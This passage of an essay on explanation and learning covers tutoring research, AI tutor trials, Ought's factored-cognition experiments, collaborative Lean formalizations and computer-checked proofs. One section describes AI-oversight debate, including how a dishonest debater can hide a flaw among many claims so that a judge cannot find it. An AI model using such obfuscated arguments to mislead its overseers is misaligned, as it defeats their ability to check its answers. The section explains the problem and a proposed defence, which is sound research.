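For the last two experiments, the researchers rewrote the materials for beginners, taught the prerequisites first, and compared text only with computer tutors. The advantage of dialogue almost vanished. Students who used one of the programs scored higher on a fill-in-the-blanks test than those who read the lessons, but the other results were ties. Even students who only read, without writing any answers, did about as well as the rest. Dialogue therefore helped a great deal when the material was meant for people who knew more than the students did, but very little when the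 text suited them.

VanLehn and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that the tutors supplied ideas that the lessons took for granted. For example, anyone who has taken a semester of physics is used to treating horizontal and vertical motion separately, and a beginner who isn't will struggle with an explanation that depends on it. If so, beginners did not receive the same content from the tutors and the text. Unlike a printed lesson, a tutor can add the missing idea only for the students who need it.

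This fits Thurston's account of his foliation papers, which relied on background that readers lacked. It fits less well with his estimate that colleagues can explain in minutes what takes days to read. He meant colleagues in the same subfield, who ought to resemble the prepared students, yet those students learned as much from reading as from conversation, in half the time. But the lessons they read were much easier to follow than a research paper, because they explained each point in several ways and covered a problem that the student had just tried to solve. In the second experiment, prepared students who read passages from an ordinary textbook did no better afterwards than students who had received no instruction.

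We also can't draw conclusions about tacit knowledge from these experiments. While choosing problems, VanLehn and colleagues wrote out each solution step by step to make sure that none required tacit knowledge. That made a fair comparison possible, but it excluded the kind of knowledge that people most often say text can't convey.

### What human tutors actually do

In 2011 VanLehn reviewed the experiments on tutoring in *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*. He found that human tutoring had an effect size of 0.79 over teaching the same content without tutoring. Many people had believed it was about 2, a figure the psychologist Benjamin Bloom put forward in 1984. Intelligent tutoring systems, most of which respond to each step of a student's work, had an effect size of 0.76. Software that responds only to the final answer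 reached 0.31, according to the summary of his results in the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*.

A problem from a later chapter by VanLehn, in *What Do Human Tutors Do*, shows why it helps to check steps as well as answers. A roller coaster starts from rest 200 metres up, and students have to find its speed at ground level, ignoring friction. Its energy at the top is mgh, where m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height. At the bottom its energy is ½mv², where v is its speed. Setting these equal gives v = √(2gh), or about 63 metres per second. VanLehn's printed solution mistakenly leaves out the ½ and gets 44.7. Software that checks only answers could mark 44.7 wrong, but software that checks steps could show the student the line where the ½ is missing.

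Human tutors could do far more than this, but VanLehn reports that they seldom do. They rarely ask questions that would reveal a particular misconception, and when a student makes a mistake they usually just teach the correct idea again. Students don't ask many questions either. In one study of 28 hours of typed tutoring, medical students taking a demanding physiology course asked only about three substantial questions an hour. Tutors often ask "Do you understand?", but weaker students tend to say yes whether or not they do.

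Knowing a student well seems to matter less than one might expect. Tutors who worked with one student for a long time were no more effective than tutors who kept switching students. But tutoring improved when researchers told tutors which correct ideas a student had not yet learned. This suggests that effective tutoring depends on a fairly ordinary skill, finding out what the student is missing and supplying it. Software can do this too if someone has listed the steps in advance. Each step becomes a small question with a checkable answer, and these questions provide nearly all the benefit of a human tutor.

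A question may help even a learner who only overhears it. VanLehn and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who watched a computer tutor lecture on computer literacy learned as much as students whom the program had tutored. When the researchers inserted probing questions into the lecture, the students who watched learned more than the tutored students, though the questions may also have added content.

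The effect sizes in the review are probably higher than a school could expect. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016) found a median of 0.66 across 50 evaluations, but the result depended heavily on whether researchers used a locally written test, which may match the lesson more closely, or a standardized one. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a pooled figure of only 0.29 for structured human tutoring programmes.

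### Correct answers without the skill

If two-way exchange were enough, practising with a chatbot should help students, since it can respond to anything they type. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the study as a randomized trial in autumn 2023, in which nearly 1,000 students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a guarded version that gave hints prepared by teachers and withheld solutions, and some with neither.

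During practice, students with the plain chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems correctly than students working alone, and students with the guarded tutor solved 127 per cent more, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. On a later exam that everyone took without help, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had practised alone, and the guarded-tutor group scored about the same as those students.

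Suppose an exercise asks for the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. A student working alone might look for two numbers that multiply to give 6 and add up to 5, try 1 and 6, reject them, and find 2 and 3. A student with the chatbot could ask for the solutions, copy them down, and get full marks. Both students give the same answer, but only the first has practised choosing a method and noticing when an attempt fails. The exam will have a different equation, so remembering 2 and 3 won't help. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, says that students used the chatbot as a "crutch". A chatbot that made fewer mistakes than GPT-4 would be a more reliable crutch and might well leave them with less skill.

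The guarded tutor prevented most of the harm, but it didn't produce a gain on the exam to match the very large gain in practice. With hints, students may have had fewer choices to make themselves. A student who reads "look for two numbers that add up to 5" still has to find the numbers, but no longer has to think of looking for them. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students also overestimated how much they had learned with AI.

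### Newer trials of AI tutors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a mathematics tutoring trial that Google's LearnLM Team and the education company Eedi ran with 165 students at five British secondary schools. Some students chatted with human tutors. Others chatted with a model that Google had trained for teaching, while a human tutor read each message it drafted and revised it where necessary. On new problems from later topics, students who had used the supervised model succeeded 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent for those with human tutors alone. The trial was small, and the organizations that ran it had built the product. The result suggests that a model can write most of the words in a good tutoring session, but the trial didn't test the model without a person checking its messages.

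The experiment most relevant to proof is reported in *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025). It involved 148 students learning to write proofs. Some had an AI system that reviewed their drafts and a chatbot that answered questions, and they did significantly better on homework than a control group. But homework written with the tools available is weak evidence of learning, since the Turkish students also did better during practice. Students who used the proof reviewer more often also tended to score higher on the final exam, though they may have worked harder too.

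Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier trials of AI and learning, not limited to mathematics, and found an average effect size of 0.19. They also found six experiments in which researchers randomly steered some learners towards using an AI tool as a tutor or study aid rather than to get the work done. Later test scores rose in four of the six. In the Turkish trial, the guarded tutor had an advantage of 0.18 over the plain chatbot. All of these learners had an AI tool that could respond to them, and what they learned depended on what they asked it to do.

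### What the other person contributes

Good explanation often happens "person to person", but personal contact does not seem to be the main reason it works. Children learned from recorded gestures, readers kept up with tutored students when the text suited them, and software that checked each step did almost as well as a human tutor. The most likely common cause is a match between the explanation and what the learner lacks, provided that the learner still has to do the thinking. McKay's four sentences about the multiplication table are a printed explanation of this kind.

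The fourth physics experiment gives the best evidence that conversation itself adds something. Talking had an advantage of 0.65 over typing, even though the tutor and the problems were the same. The students who typed had to wait for each reply, so the gap may reflect speed more than the sound of a voice. But Thurston valued conversation partly for its speed, and a reader who writes to an author about a difficult step may wait weeks for a reply.

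All of this evidence comes from school mathematics, introductory college courses and elementary physics, where teachers already know the answers and the common mistakes. For each physics problem, VanLehn and colleagues listed in advance about five points that a good answer should contain and about five misconceptions to watch for, and they built both the lessons and the computer tutors from those lists. Nobody has such a list for a new theorem. Its author may not know which step other people will find hard until someone gets stuck on it and asks, as members of the Orsay seminar did when they wrote to Thurston.

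## Attempts to split mathematical work into small checkable questions

The physics researchers could list the points of a good answer in advance because they already understood the physics. Some people who work on AI safety want to know whether a crowd could solve a problem by asking and answering small, checkable questions, even if nobody in the crowd understood the whole problem. If this worked for mathematics, it would be the most direct evidence against the claim that explicit questions can't recover what is lost in writing.

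### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

The non-profit research organisation Ought took up this idea in 2018 and called it factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving hard problems with "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who don't know the big picture. In its thought experiment, someone has 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy may in turn have 100 copies to help, and so on.

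Nobody thinks about the problem for more than 15 minutes, but two layers of assistants make 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work. A third layer brings the total to over 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person.

To try this with real people, Ought's researchers designed "workspaces", each showing one question, a scratchpad for notes and a place to ask sub-questions. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for someone else, who sees that question but not the larger problem. Whoever then picks up the original workspace works from the returned answer and the notes. If a question involves a text too long to type out, such as a whole book, people can also pass on pointers, which are references to longer documents that the next person can open.

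The participants share no memory, so anything a person learns but doesn't write down is lost. The researchers wanted this because it makes participants write out all their reasoning, which other people can then inspect and a machine-learning model can learn to imitate.

In principle, people working this way can carry out any calculation that a computer can. Ought reported a demonstration by its engineer Derek Elkins, using software that records what people do in workspaces and repeats it when the same situation comes up. He worked through two tiny expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and the recorded actions were enough to evaluate every later expression automatically. So if a tree of short tasks fails to solve a problem, the difficulty is in finding the right procedure using only short tasks, rather than in running it.

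### A problem from the middle of a textbook

Ought's researchers thought that a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook would be particularly hard to solve this way. By that point, a reader has solved many easier problems and built up concepts and habits that suggest what to try. Someone who opens the book at that page can read the same text but can't acquire those habits in fifteen minutes, and the next person has to start again.

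The researchers proposed replacing these slowly built concepts with explicit records. Participants would turn each statement in the relevant parts of the book into a structured description of its meaning, linked to descriptions of every term in it. Other participants could then ask whether a statement with one meaning implies a statement with another. Avigad, Dean and Mumma did something similar for Euclid's diagrams, but they were experts analysing a single skill.

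The researchers said they weren't sure how to split mathematical work into small checkable questions. They admitted that the approach resembled old-fashioned AI, whose builders tried to write knowledge down as explicit rules and mostly failed. They hoped to do better because they could use an enormous number of questions. Nobody would ask them all, since a model would learn from a sample of the answers to predict the result of the whole tree of questions.

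### Every group of prime order is cyclic

A standard exercise in algebra is to show that every group of prime order is cyclic. The order of a group is the number of its elements, and a group is cyclic if repeating one element produces all of them. The five rotations of a regular pentagon are an example. Repeatedly turning the pentagon by two-fifths of a circle gives rotations of two-fifths, four-fifths, one-fifth and three-fifths, and then returns it to where it started.

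Suppose G is a group with p elements, where p is prime. A novice who knows the definition of a group can check the answer to each of these questions in a few minutes:

1. Does G have an element other than the identity? Yes, because p is at least 2. Call one such element g.
2. Must the list g, g², g³, … eventually repeat? Yes, because G is finite.
3. If gʲ = gᵏ and j is smaller than k, what is gᵏ⁻ʲ? It is the identity, because gʲ cancels.
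4. Do the powers of g form a group by themselves? Yes. The product of two powers is a power, the identity is one of them, and if gᵐ is the identity then gᵐ⁻ⁱ cancels gⁱ.
5. By Lagrange's theorem, the size of any group inside G divides p. Which numbers divide p? Only 1 and p.
6. Could the group of powers have just one element? No, because it contains both g and the identity.
7. So how many elements does it have? It has p, which is all of G.

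A novice who doesn't know Lagrange's theorem can ask for its proof to be split up too. Let H be a group inside G. Multiplying every element of H by a fixed element a of G gives a batch of elements. Does each batch have as many elements as H? If two batches share an element, are they the same batch? Does every element of G lie in some batch? The answer is yes each time, so G splits into separate batches the size of H, and the size of H must divide the size of G.

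The answers now complete the logic, but they don't include the decision, made before question 2, to look at the group generated by a single element. A novice starting from only the statement might just as reasonably ask whether the elements of G commute, or try to fill in the multiplication table for p = 5 and get lost among its 25 entries. The proof of Lagrange's theorem depends on a similar decision, to multiply H by a.

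In this case a novice could probably recover the decision by asking what the proof has to produce. It needs an element whose powers are the whole of G, so it makes sense to choose an element and count its powers. Ought's researchers hoped people would begin with questions like this about which approach to take, and give those questions their own tree. It is much harder to think of a general question that would lead a novice to McKay's lists or the Gaussian integers.

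The example also separates three outcomes that people tend to confuse. People working together can solve a problem, so that the right answer appears at the top of the tree. A person can become rightly convinced of the answer, as a novice does by checking all seven steps. A person can also gain expertise, which shows when they meet the next problem, such as whether every group with six elements is cyclic. The argument fails there at question 5, because 2 and 3 also divide 6, and the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle are a counterexample. Repeating a rotation gives at most three of them, and repeating a reflection gives two. Someone who understood the purpose of question 5 might find this, while someone who only confirmed seven answers might not.

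### The relay experiment

Ought began testing the idea on people in 2018. In the experiment closest to mathematics, called Relay, participants took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually call for a short computer program. Each person worked for ten minutes and then left, passing on their code and notes. The organisers did not require sub-questions, because they wanted to see what strategies people would invent.

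Ought reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, working about 47 hours in total. They solved four of the problems. On average, each problem received about seven attempts, or 70 minutes of work.

Project Euler's first and easiest problem, to find the sum of all the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000, shows how a handover can go wrong. Suppose someone writes a program that adds the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 5 and gets 266,333. The program counts the multiples of 15 twice, and the right answer is 233,168. The next person may trust the program and spend all ten minutes on something else.

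Bugs of this general kind did occur, and participants who were strangers found it hard to be confident in each other's work. Ought gave two more reasons not to blame the failures on splitting the work. Skill varied so much that some participants could not have solved the puzzles even on their own. Few people came back often enough to get into the habit of helping the next person instead of chasing the answer, which took several attempts. Ought did not report a comparison with individuals who had 70 uninterrupted minutes, so it is hard to say whether four out of forty is a bad result.

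In another set of experiments, Ought did make people split questions. Groups of seven to ten mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person five or ten minutes took a group at least an hour or two, so the groups finished only a few in the hour they had. Ought was confident that the groups could learn to do this reliably, and said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It described all of this work as exploratory, which seems right, since we learn more from it about how to run such a test than about what the result would be.

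### Small errors add up

Researchers soon began running these experiments on language models, which were cheaper than human participants. The research group EleutherAI tested splitting on GPT-3, a 2020 model that was bad at arithmetic. GPT-3 had to evaluate nested expressions such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1, either directly or by writing out each step (18 + 7, then 25 × 1, then 25 − 1). At the lowest level of nesting, it got 66 per cent right step by step and 15 per cent directly. At the next level the figures were 39 and 4 per cent, and at the third they were 17 and 2 per cent.

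Splitting helped a great deal, but accuracy still fell quickly as the problems grew. The same happened with functions defined in terms of several copies of other functions, where the work branches. Accuracy there fell from 22 to 6 to 1 per cent with splitting, and from about 3 to 1 to 0 per cent without. The worked examples that EleutherAI printed for this task contain mistakes, which may have lowered the scores. One example gives 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38 instead of 32 + 44, though its final answer of 76 is correct.

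On multiple-choice word problems, splitting made almost no difference. GPT-3 scored about 22 per cent with worked explanations in its prompt and 21 per cent without them, when guessing would give 20. EleutherAI suggested that the explanations left out the hard part, getting from the words to the right calculation. Current models solve all these tasks easily, so the scores are only of historical interest. Splitting helped on tasks where a fixed procedure determined each step, but not on the word problems, where the model had to work out which calculation to do.

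A single wrong step usually made the final answer wrong. If a solution has 100 steps and each has an independent 0.99 probability of being right, the probability that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To raise that to 0.95, each step would need a probability of about 0.9995 of being right.

But this calculation holds only if nobody notices a mistake. If a perfect checker sends back every wrong step, the 100 steps take about 101 attempts on average and the result is always right. Without a checker, having three people answer each question separately and taking the majority answer raises the chance of success from 37 to about 97 per cent, provided their mistakes are unrelated. So compounding error is a serious objection to splitting up work only when people can't check the steps, and in mathematics they often can.

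### Experience that nobody can hand over

Some critics of factored cognition think it would fail even if nobody made mistakes. One proposed that a sub-problem is a piece of work whose useful result is short. "Does this group of six elements contain a subgroup of four?" is a sub-problem because the only useful result is "no". An hour spent playing with the symmetries of a triangle also teaches a person something, but probably no short message could convey it. A person working alone can use everything they noticed in that hour, while others in a tree of people have only the messages they receive.

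The same critic describes skill as a stock of mental primitives, steps the mind takes all at once and can't look inside. Most adults go from 5 × 8 to 40 this way. A programmer also goes straight from 2¹⁰ to 1,024, while other people have to keep doubling. An algebraist who reads "prime order" probably thinks of the powers of an element just as quickly. People build most of these primitives by seeing many examples, often over years, so participants who stay for 15 minutes can use the ones they already have but can't acquire many new ones.

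The critic also argues that people think by going back and forth between questions and answers, because each answer helps them ask a better question. Suppose every answer increases someone's grasp of a problem by a fixed percentage. A person thinking alone might gain only half a per cent from each question but get through 1,000 of them, multiplying their grasp by 1.005¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 147. A participant in a tree might receive ten excellent answers that each add 20 per cent, multiplying their grasp by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. Nobody has measured these percentages, and "grasp" has no obvious unit, but this toy model shows why a few good answers might be a poor substitute for a long period of thought.

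Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has given the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as an example of a case that would be hard to split up. In the best-known story, a friend read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the street has between 50 and 500 houses. Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he had seen the answer must be a continued fraction and had then asked himself which one.

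With hindsight the solution splits up easily. If the house is number x in a street of n houses, the condition becomes x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 gives

(2n + 1)² = 2(2x)² + 1

so the fraction (2n + 1)/2x is very close to √2. The continued fraction for √2 is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), and cutting it off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. The last of these fits a street of the right length. It makes n = 288 and x = 204.

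A novice can check every line of this but would hardly have thought of √2. A large group of novices could solve the puzzle without it by dividing up the street lengths from 50 to 500 and checking, for each length n, whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square. That is 451 questions for people with calculators, and the answer is yes only for 288. Anyone who checked the arithmetic would be rightly convinced, but no one would have learned anything about √2. So the story is good evidence that expertise is hard to split up, but weaker evidence that solutions are. Trying every case only works when there are few cases, however, and the theorem about groups covers infinitely many primes.

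The critic was 85 per cent confident that Ought would never get people, working in sessions of up to 30 minutes, to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. Defenders of factored cognition agree that a small group probably couldn't do it, but they think a failure would be weak evidence about very large trees. Ought had always expected to need tricks such as reusing old answers and automating some of the splitting. It had also chosen tasks on which success would be impressive but failure wouldn't be decisive. This is a fair reply, but since nobody can hire a million people for 15 minutes each, it makes the idea hard to test.

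### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Everyone in the tree so far has been trying to help, but researchers who hope to supervise AI systems by splitting up arguments also have to consider someone who chooses the pieces to mislead. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in 2019 on ways for people to get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. The researchers wanted these people to be rightly convinced, but did not need them to gain expertise.

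The main method was debate. Two experts, who might later be AI systems, defend different answers and break their arguments into smaller and smaller claims, until the judge has to examine only one of them. The honest debater is supposed to steer the judge to the false claim in the other side's argument. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a problem they called obfuscated arguments. In trials with people debating physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could tell where.

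The debater can defend a false statement F by picking a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claiming that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, only the second claim is false. If A is false, only the first claim is false, because in logic a false statement implies anything. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true therefore can't tell which claim is false. With a slightly more careful version of the trick, the debater can keep splitting claims until, after ten rounds, there are 1,024 and only one is false.

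*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to show the same thing. Suppose a debater says that 8051 is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, and the square root of 8051 is just under 90. So the debater can split the claim into five: 8051 has no factor from 2 to 20, none from 21 to 40, none from 41 to 60, none from 61 to 80 and none from 81 to 89. Only the last is false, because 8051 = 83 × 97.

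With a number this small, the opponent can find the 83. But if the number has several hundred digits and is the product of two large primes, nobody has published a practical way to find a factor on an ordinary computer. A few rounds of random testing will show that the number isn't prime without revealing a factor, so the opponent can say only that one of the claims must be false. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest side's long argument, and a judge who inspects one claim at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it.

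Barnes and Christiano also gave an explanation that applies to mathematicians' intuition. An expert's real reason for believing something may be a feel for the subject gained by working through many problems. To persuade a layperson, the expert has to replace that feel with an argument whose steps the layperson can follow, and this argument may be enormously long. Experts can therefore be right to feel confident in many conclusions even if they couldn't write out such arguments for them in a reasonable time.

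Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate that reduces the problem. One debater, Alice, splits her argument into claims, and the other, Bob, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. Suppose she has made ten claims, and both debaters know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, she has a nine in ten chance of gaining 0.1 points and a one in ten chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, because Alice has to show that his doubts are misplaced.

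But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting every step a little. An honest Alice is sure to come out ahead only if her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument stable if, for some number ρ, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing when each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. If there are 300 studies, 200 are favourable, and 50 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. Choosing the 50 at random would give each favourable study a one in four chance of being wrong, and the conclusion would be certain to change, so ρ is 4, far smaller than the number of studies.

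By this measure, an ordinary proof is the least stable kind of argument, because its conclusion depends on every step. If there are q steps and no two fail together, the conclusion is in doubt with probability qε, the highest possible for an argument with q parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that their method takes less work than reading the whole argument when ρ is much smaller than q, so it saves nothing on a bare chain of deductions. A proof with several independent routes to its main lemmas, of the kind Avigad says mathematicians try to write, would do better. Bob's task also becomes about eight times harder with each extra claim Alice makes at once, so she has to split her argument into a few pieces at a time.

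An earlier version defined stability slightly differently, which made their main theorem wrong. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error.

### The 2023 blueprint

Mathematicians can also guard against hidden flaws by insisting on a formal proof. The debater who calls 8051 prime can't supply one, because a proof assistant would reject whichever claim is false. It would also catch the errors that accumulated when strangers worked on Project Euler puzzles. This is largely why the most successful attempts to split up mathematics have been formalization projects.

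The best-documented attempt concerns the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Take strings of 0s and 1s of a fixed length and add them digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0. Adding any two members of the set {000, 001, 010, 011} gives another member, so the set doesn't grow. The four members of {000, 001, 010, 100} have seven different sums, so that set nearly doubles. The theorem states that a set that barely grows must be close to a group. More precisely, if the set of sums of two members of A is at most K times as large as A, then A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of a single subgroup no larger than A.

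Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved this in November 2023. *Proof assistants (part 2)* (Watkins, 2025) describes their paper as 33 pages long and mostly self-contained. Tao then invited volunteers to formalize the proof in Lean. They worked from a blueprint that broke the argument into small lemmas and included a graph of how the lemmas depended on each other. Anyone could claim a lemma and upload a proof for Lean to check. The volunteers finished in about three weeks.

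Tao (2023), in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, wrote that many contributors had worked on one piece "without necessarily understanding the global proof". Some did not even work in a neighbouring field. In the Scientific American interview *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, he said that more than 20 people took part and that he didn't have to check their contributions line by line. He said mathematicians normally collaborate in groups of at most five because they have to trust each other. Tao called this separation "decoupling" in a social media post. People can prove lemmas without knowing the whole argument, and those who know it don't need to know much about Lean.

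This comes close to what Ought had in mind, with small contributions from people who couldn't see the whole problem. The mathematics was at the edge of research, but there were two large differences from Relay. The theorem already had a proof, and people who understood that proof had divided it into parts. Tao estimated that he contributed only about 5 per cent of the code. He spent most of his time organizing the blueprint and coordinating the volunteers, which he had not expected.

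Dividing the proof into separate lemmas took skill. Floris van Doorn, one of the volunteers, replied to Tao that it isn't easy to describe a proof in such detail that an outsider can formalize one lemma without knowing its context. The volunteers were skilled too. Van Doorn found the blueprint detailed enough to work from fairly easily, "at least for a Lean expert". Another volunteer, Rémy Degenne, didn't touch the main argument but contributed more than 5,000 lines, all on background facts about entropy, a measure of randomness that the proof relies on.

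The project achieved the first two of the three outcomes. The volunteers produced a complete formal proof, and everyone involved could rightly be convinced of the theorem, including those who had seen only a small part of the proof. Nobody tested whether the volunteers had gained any expertise in the subject, and the project's design gave them little reason to gain it.

The blueprint itself may be better for this. Patrick Massot, who created the blueprint software, told the group that technical trouble with Lean wastes time, but that a vague understanding of the mathematics is the main thing that slows people down. He thought that adding detail to a blueprint either adds understanding or at least communicates more of it, and he hoped that students without access to an expert would learn from it. A hobbyist contributor said that this matched their experience. If they are right, a good list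 of small checkable pieces can convey a lot of what papers leave out, once somebody has written it. Avigad's work on modularity would suggest the same conclusion.

### Who writes the split

Finding a good way to split an unproved theorem is much harder. Tao said in his Scientific American interview that the first step with an unsolved conjecture is to break it into pieces that are easier to prove, but that mathematicians often end up with harder ones. For example, someone trying to show that a particular group is cyclic could try to classify all groups of that size, which would settle the question but might take years.

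AI systems have recently taken over part of this work. Gauss, an AI agent, formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are below a given number. In September 2025, Chou and Poiroux discussed online how much people had helped Gauss (Chou and Poiroux, 2025). Readers had noticed that many lemmas in its blueprint were very basic, and asked whether people had written them because the agent got stuck. Poiroux answered that Gauss had improved during the project, and that the gaps between lemmas were larger towards the end.

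Within a year, people had handed over much more. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an eleven-day run in August 2026 in which a team of Claude agents proved the theorem through 29,511 smaller ones. The agents wrote both the smaller statements and their proofs, and people wrote only the one-line goal. If each proof had been right with probability 0.99 and nobody had checked them, the chance that all were right would have been less than one in 10¹²⁰. Lean checked every proof. It doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving, or identify false statements before anyone tries to prove them, so other agents usually reviewed each statement before work on it began. Anthropic reports that the reviewers caught several false ones.

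This shows that the people in charge don't have to write the detailed split, but not that participants without expertise could write it, because the agents could already draw on a great deal of number theory. They also had existing work to follow. The proof uses Wiles and Taylor's argument, in the form Taylor and two other mathematicians gave it, and its opening part follows a blueprint from a project at Imperial College London.

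On the fourth night of the run, an agent was checking a lemma that another agent had expected to take a few days. It found that the proof would need Ribet's level-lowering theorem, one of the deepest results in the project, which the agents had rated at months of work. The lemma covered a large family of curves, but the project needed it only for the curve that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce, and for that curve there was a shortcut. The lemma looked like a small, self-contained question, and an agent could see that it was the wrong one only by knowing how the rest of the proof would use it.

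## Computer-checked and AI-written proofs

Lean verified the agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although nobody had followed the whole proof. Mathematicians had by then been arguing about such proofs for fifty years, because a computer can confirm every step of an argument that no person has understood.

### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced the first famous computer-assisted proof in 1976. They proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Their plan goes back to Kempe, whose 1879 argument had failed. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. If one of its countries had only three neighbours, we could merge it into one of them and colour the resulting smaller map with four colours. We could then restore the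 country and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has. The original map would need only four colours, which contradicts our assumption, so it has no such country.

Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe thought he could show that the smallest map needing more than four colours had no such country, but his argument for five neighbours was wrong. Appel and Haken replaced the country with five neighbours with nearly 2,000 larger arrangements of countries. They showed that the smallest map needing more than four colours would have to contain at least one of these arrangements, and used more than a thousand hours of computer time to rule them all out.

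A reader can grasp this plan in a few minutes, so by Hamami and Morris's standard she understands much of the proof. But she doesn't know why the computer succeeded with every arrangement on the list.

Many mathematicians were uneasy about the proof. In a passage quoted in Ng (2026), *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Thurston wrote that this had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought it reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". Doubts about correctness probably mattered more than he allowed. When Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to read the proof in the 1990s, they gave up and made their own, with 633 arrangements. They complained that, as far as they knew, nobody had checked even the part meant for human readers. Georges Gonthier settled those doubts in 2005 with a formal proof in Coq. People would still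 welcome a proof they could understand, though, as Thurston's reading predicts.

### What formalizing taught Scholze

Formalizing a proof can also help people understand it. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the two number theorists who had gone to Kyoto to question Mochizuki, challenged users of proof assistants to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. He thought it might be his most important theorem, and he had been obsessed with the proof for much of 2019. But he still had small doubts, and he suspected that nobody else had dared to read the details. The project became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

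The theorem concerns spaces with an awkward notion of size. For example, the size of a point (x, y) in the plane might be √|x| + √|y|. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both have size 1, but the point halfway between them, (½, ½), has size about 1.41. The points of size at most 1 therefore form a shape that caves in between the axes. This shape is non-convex, and many standard mathematical tools work only for convex ones.

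Volunteers led by Johan Commelin formalized the hardest part in under six months and the whole theorem by July 2022. Scholze described the first stage in a 2021 post, *Half a year of the Liquid Tensor Experiment*. The proof was correct apart from the usual small imprecisions, one of which worried him. It concerned sizes defined as the greatest lower bound of a collection of numbers, which need not belong to the collection. For example, the greatest lower bound of 1 + 1, 1 + ½, 1 + ⅓ and so on is 1, but none of these numbers equals 1. The problem was easy to fix, but Scholze thought a human referee would probably have missed it.

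Scholze also learned why his own proof worked. It makes a detour from the real numbers to certain series with whole-number coefficients, and when he issued the challenge he did not understand why the detour was necessary. When the volunteers found that they needed a lemma from convex geometry, he realized that the detour turns a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex problem about whole numbers. The proof also used a rather mysterious object whose existence depended on a distant part of topology. The volunteers had written down only the properties of it that the proof needed, and Commelin noticed that a much simpler object, which he could describe explicitly, had the same properties.

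The formalizers typed the lemmas from Scholze's lecture notes straight into Lean and wrote up each one in readable form afterwards. Scholze had expected them to digest the proof first, break it into small lemmas and then formalize those, much as Tao's volunteers did with their blueprint in 2023. Lean always displayed the current goal, and Commelin said he could see only one or two steps ahead as he worked. Scholze had had trouble with the proof because he couldn't hold all the objects in his head at once. He concluded that Lean had helped people understand it.

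This is the best example so far of explicit, checkable steps producing understanding. But the person who had the main insight had already thought about the proof for two years, and he reached that insight by asking why the lemma was there, which Lean does not do. The volunteers also got help from people in an online chat, who usually quickly resolved steps that turned out to be unclear even on paper.

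### One proof at several levels of detail

Lean's display of the current goal matters to teachers too. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, compares ordinary proofs to a chess lesson in which the teacher only reads out the moves. Beginners lose track of the position, which experts can keep in their heads. In Lean, the screen always shows the "game board", meaning the current objects, assumptions and goal.

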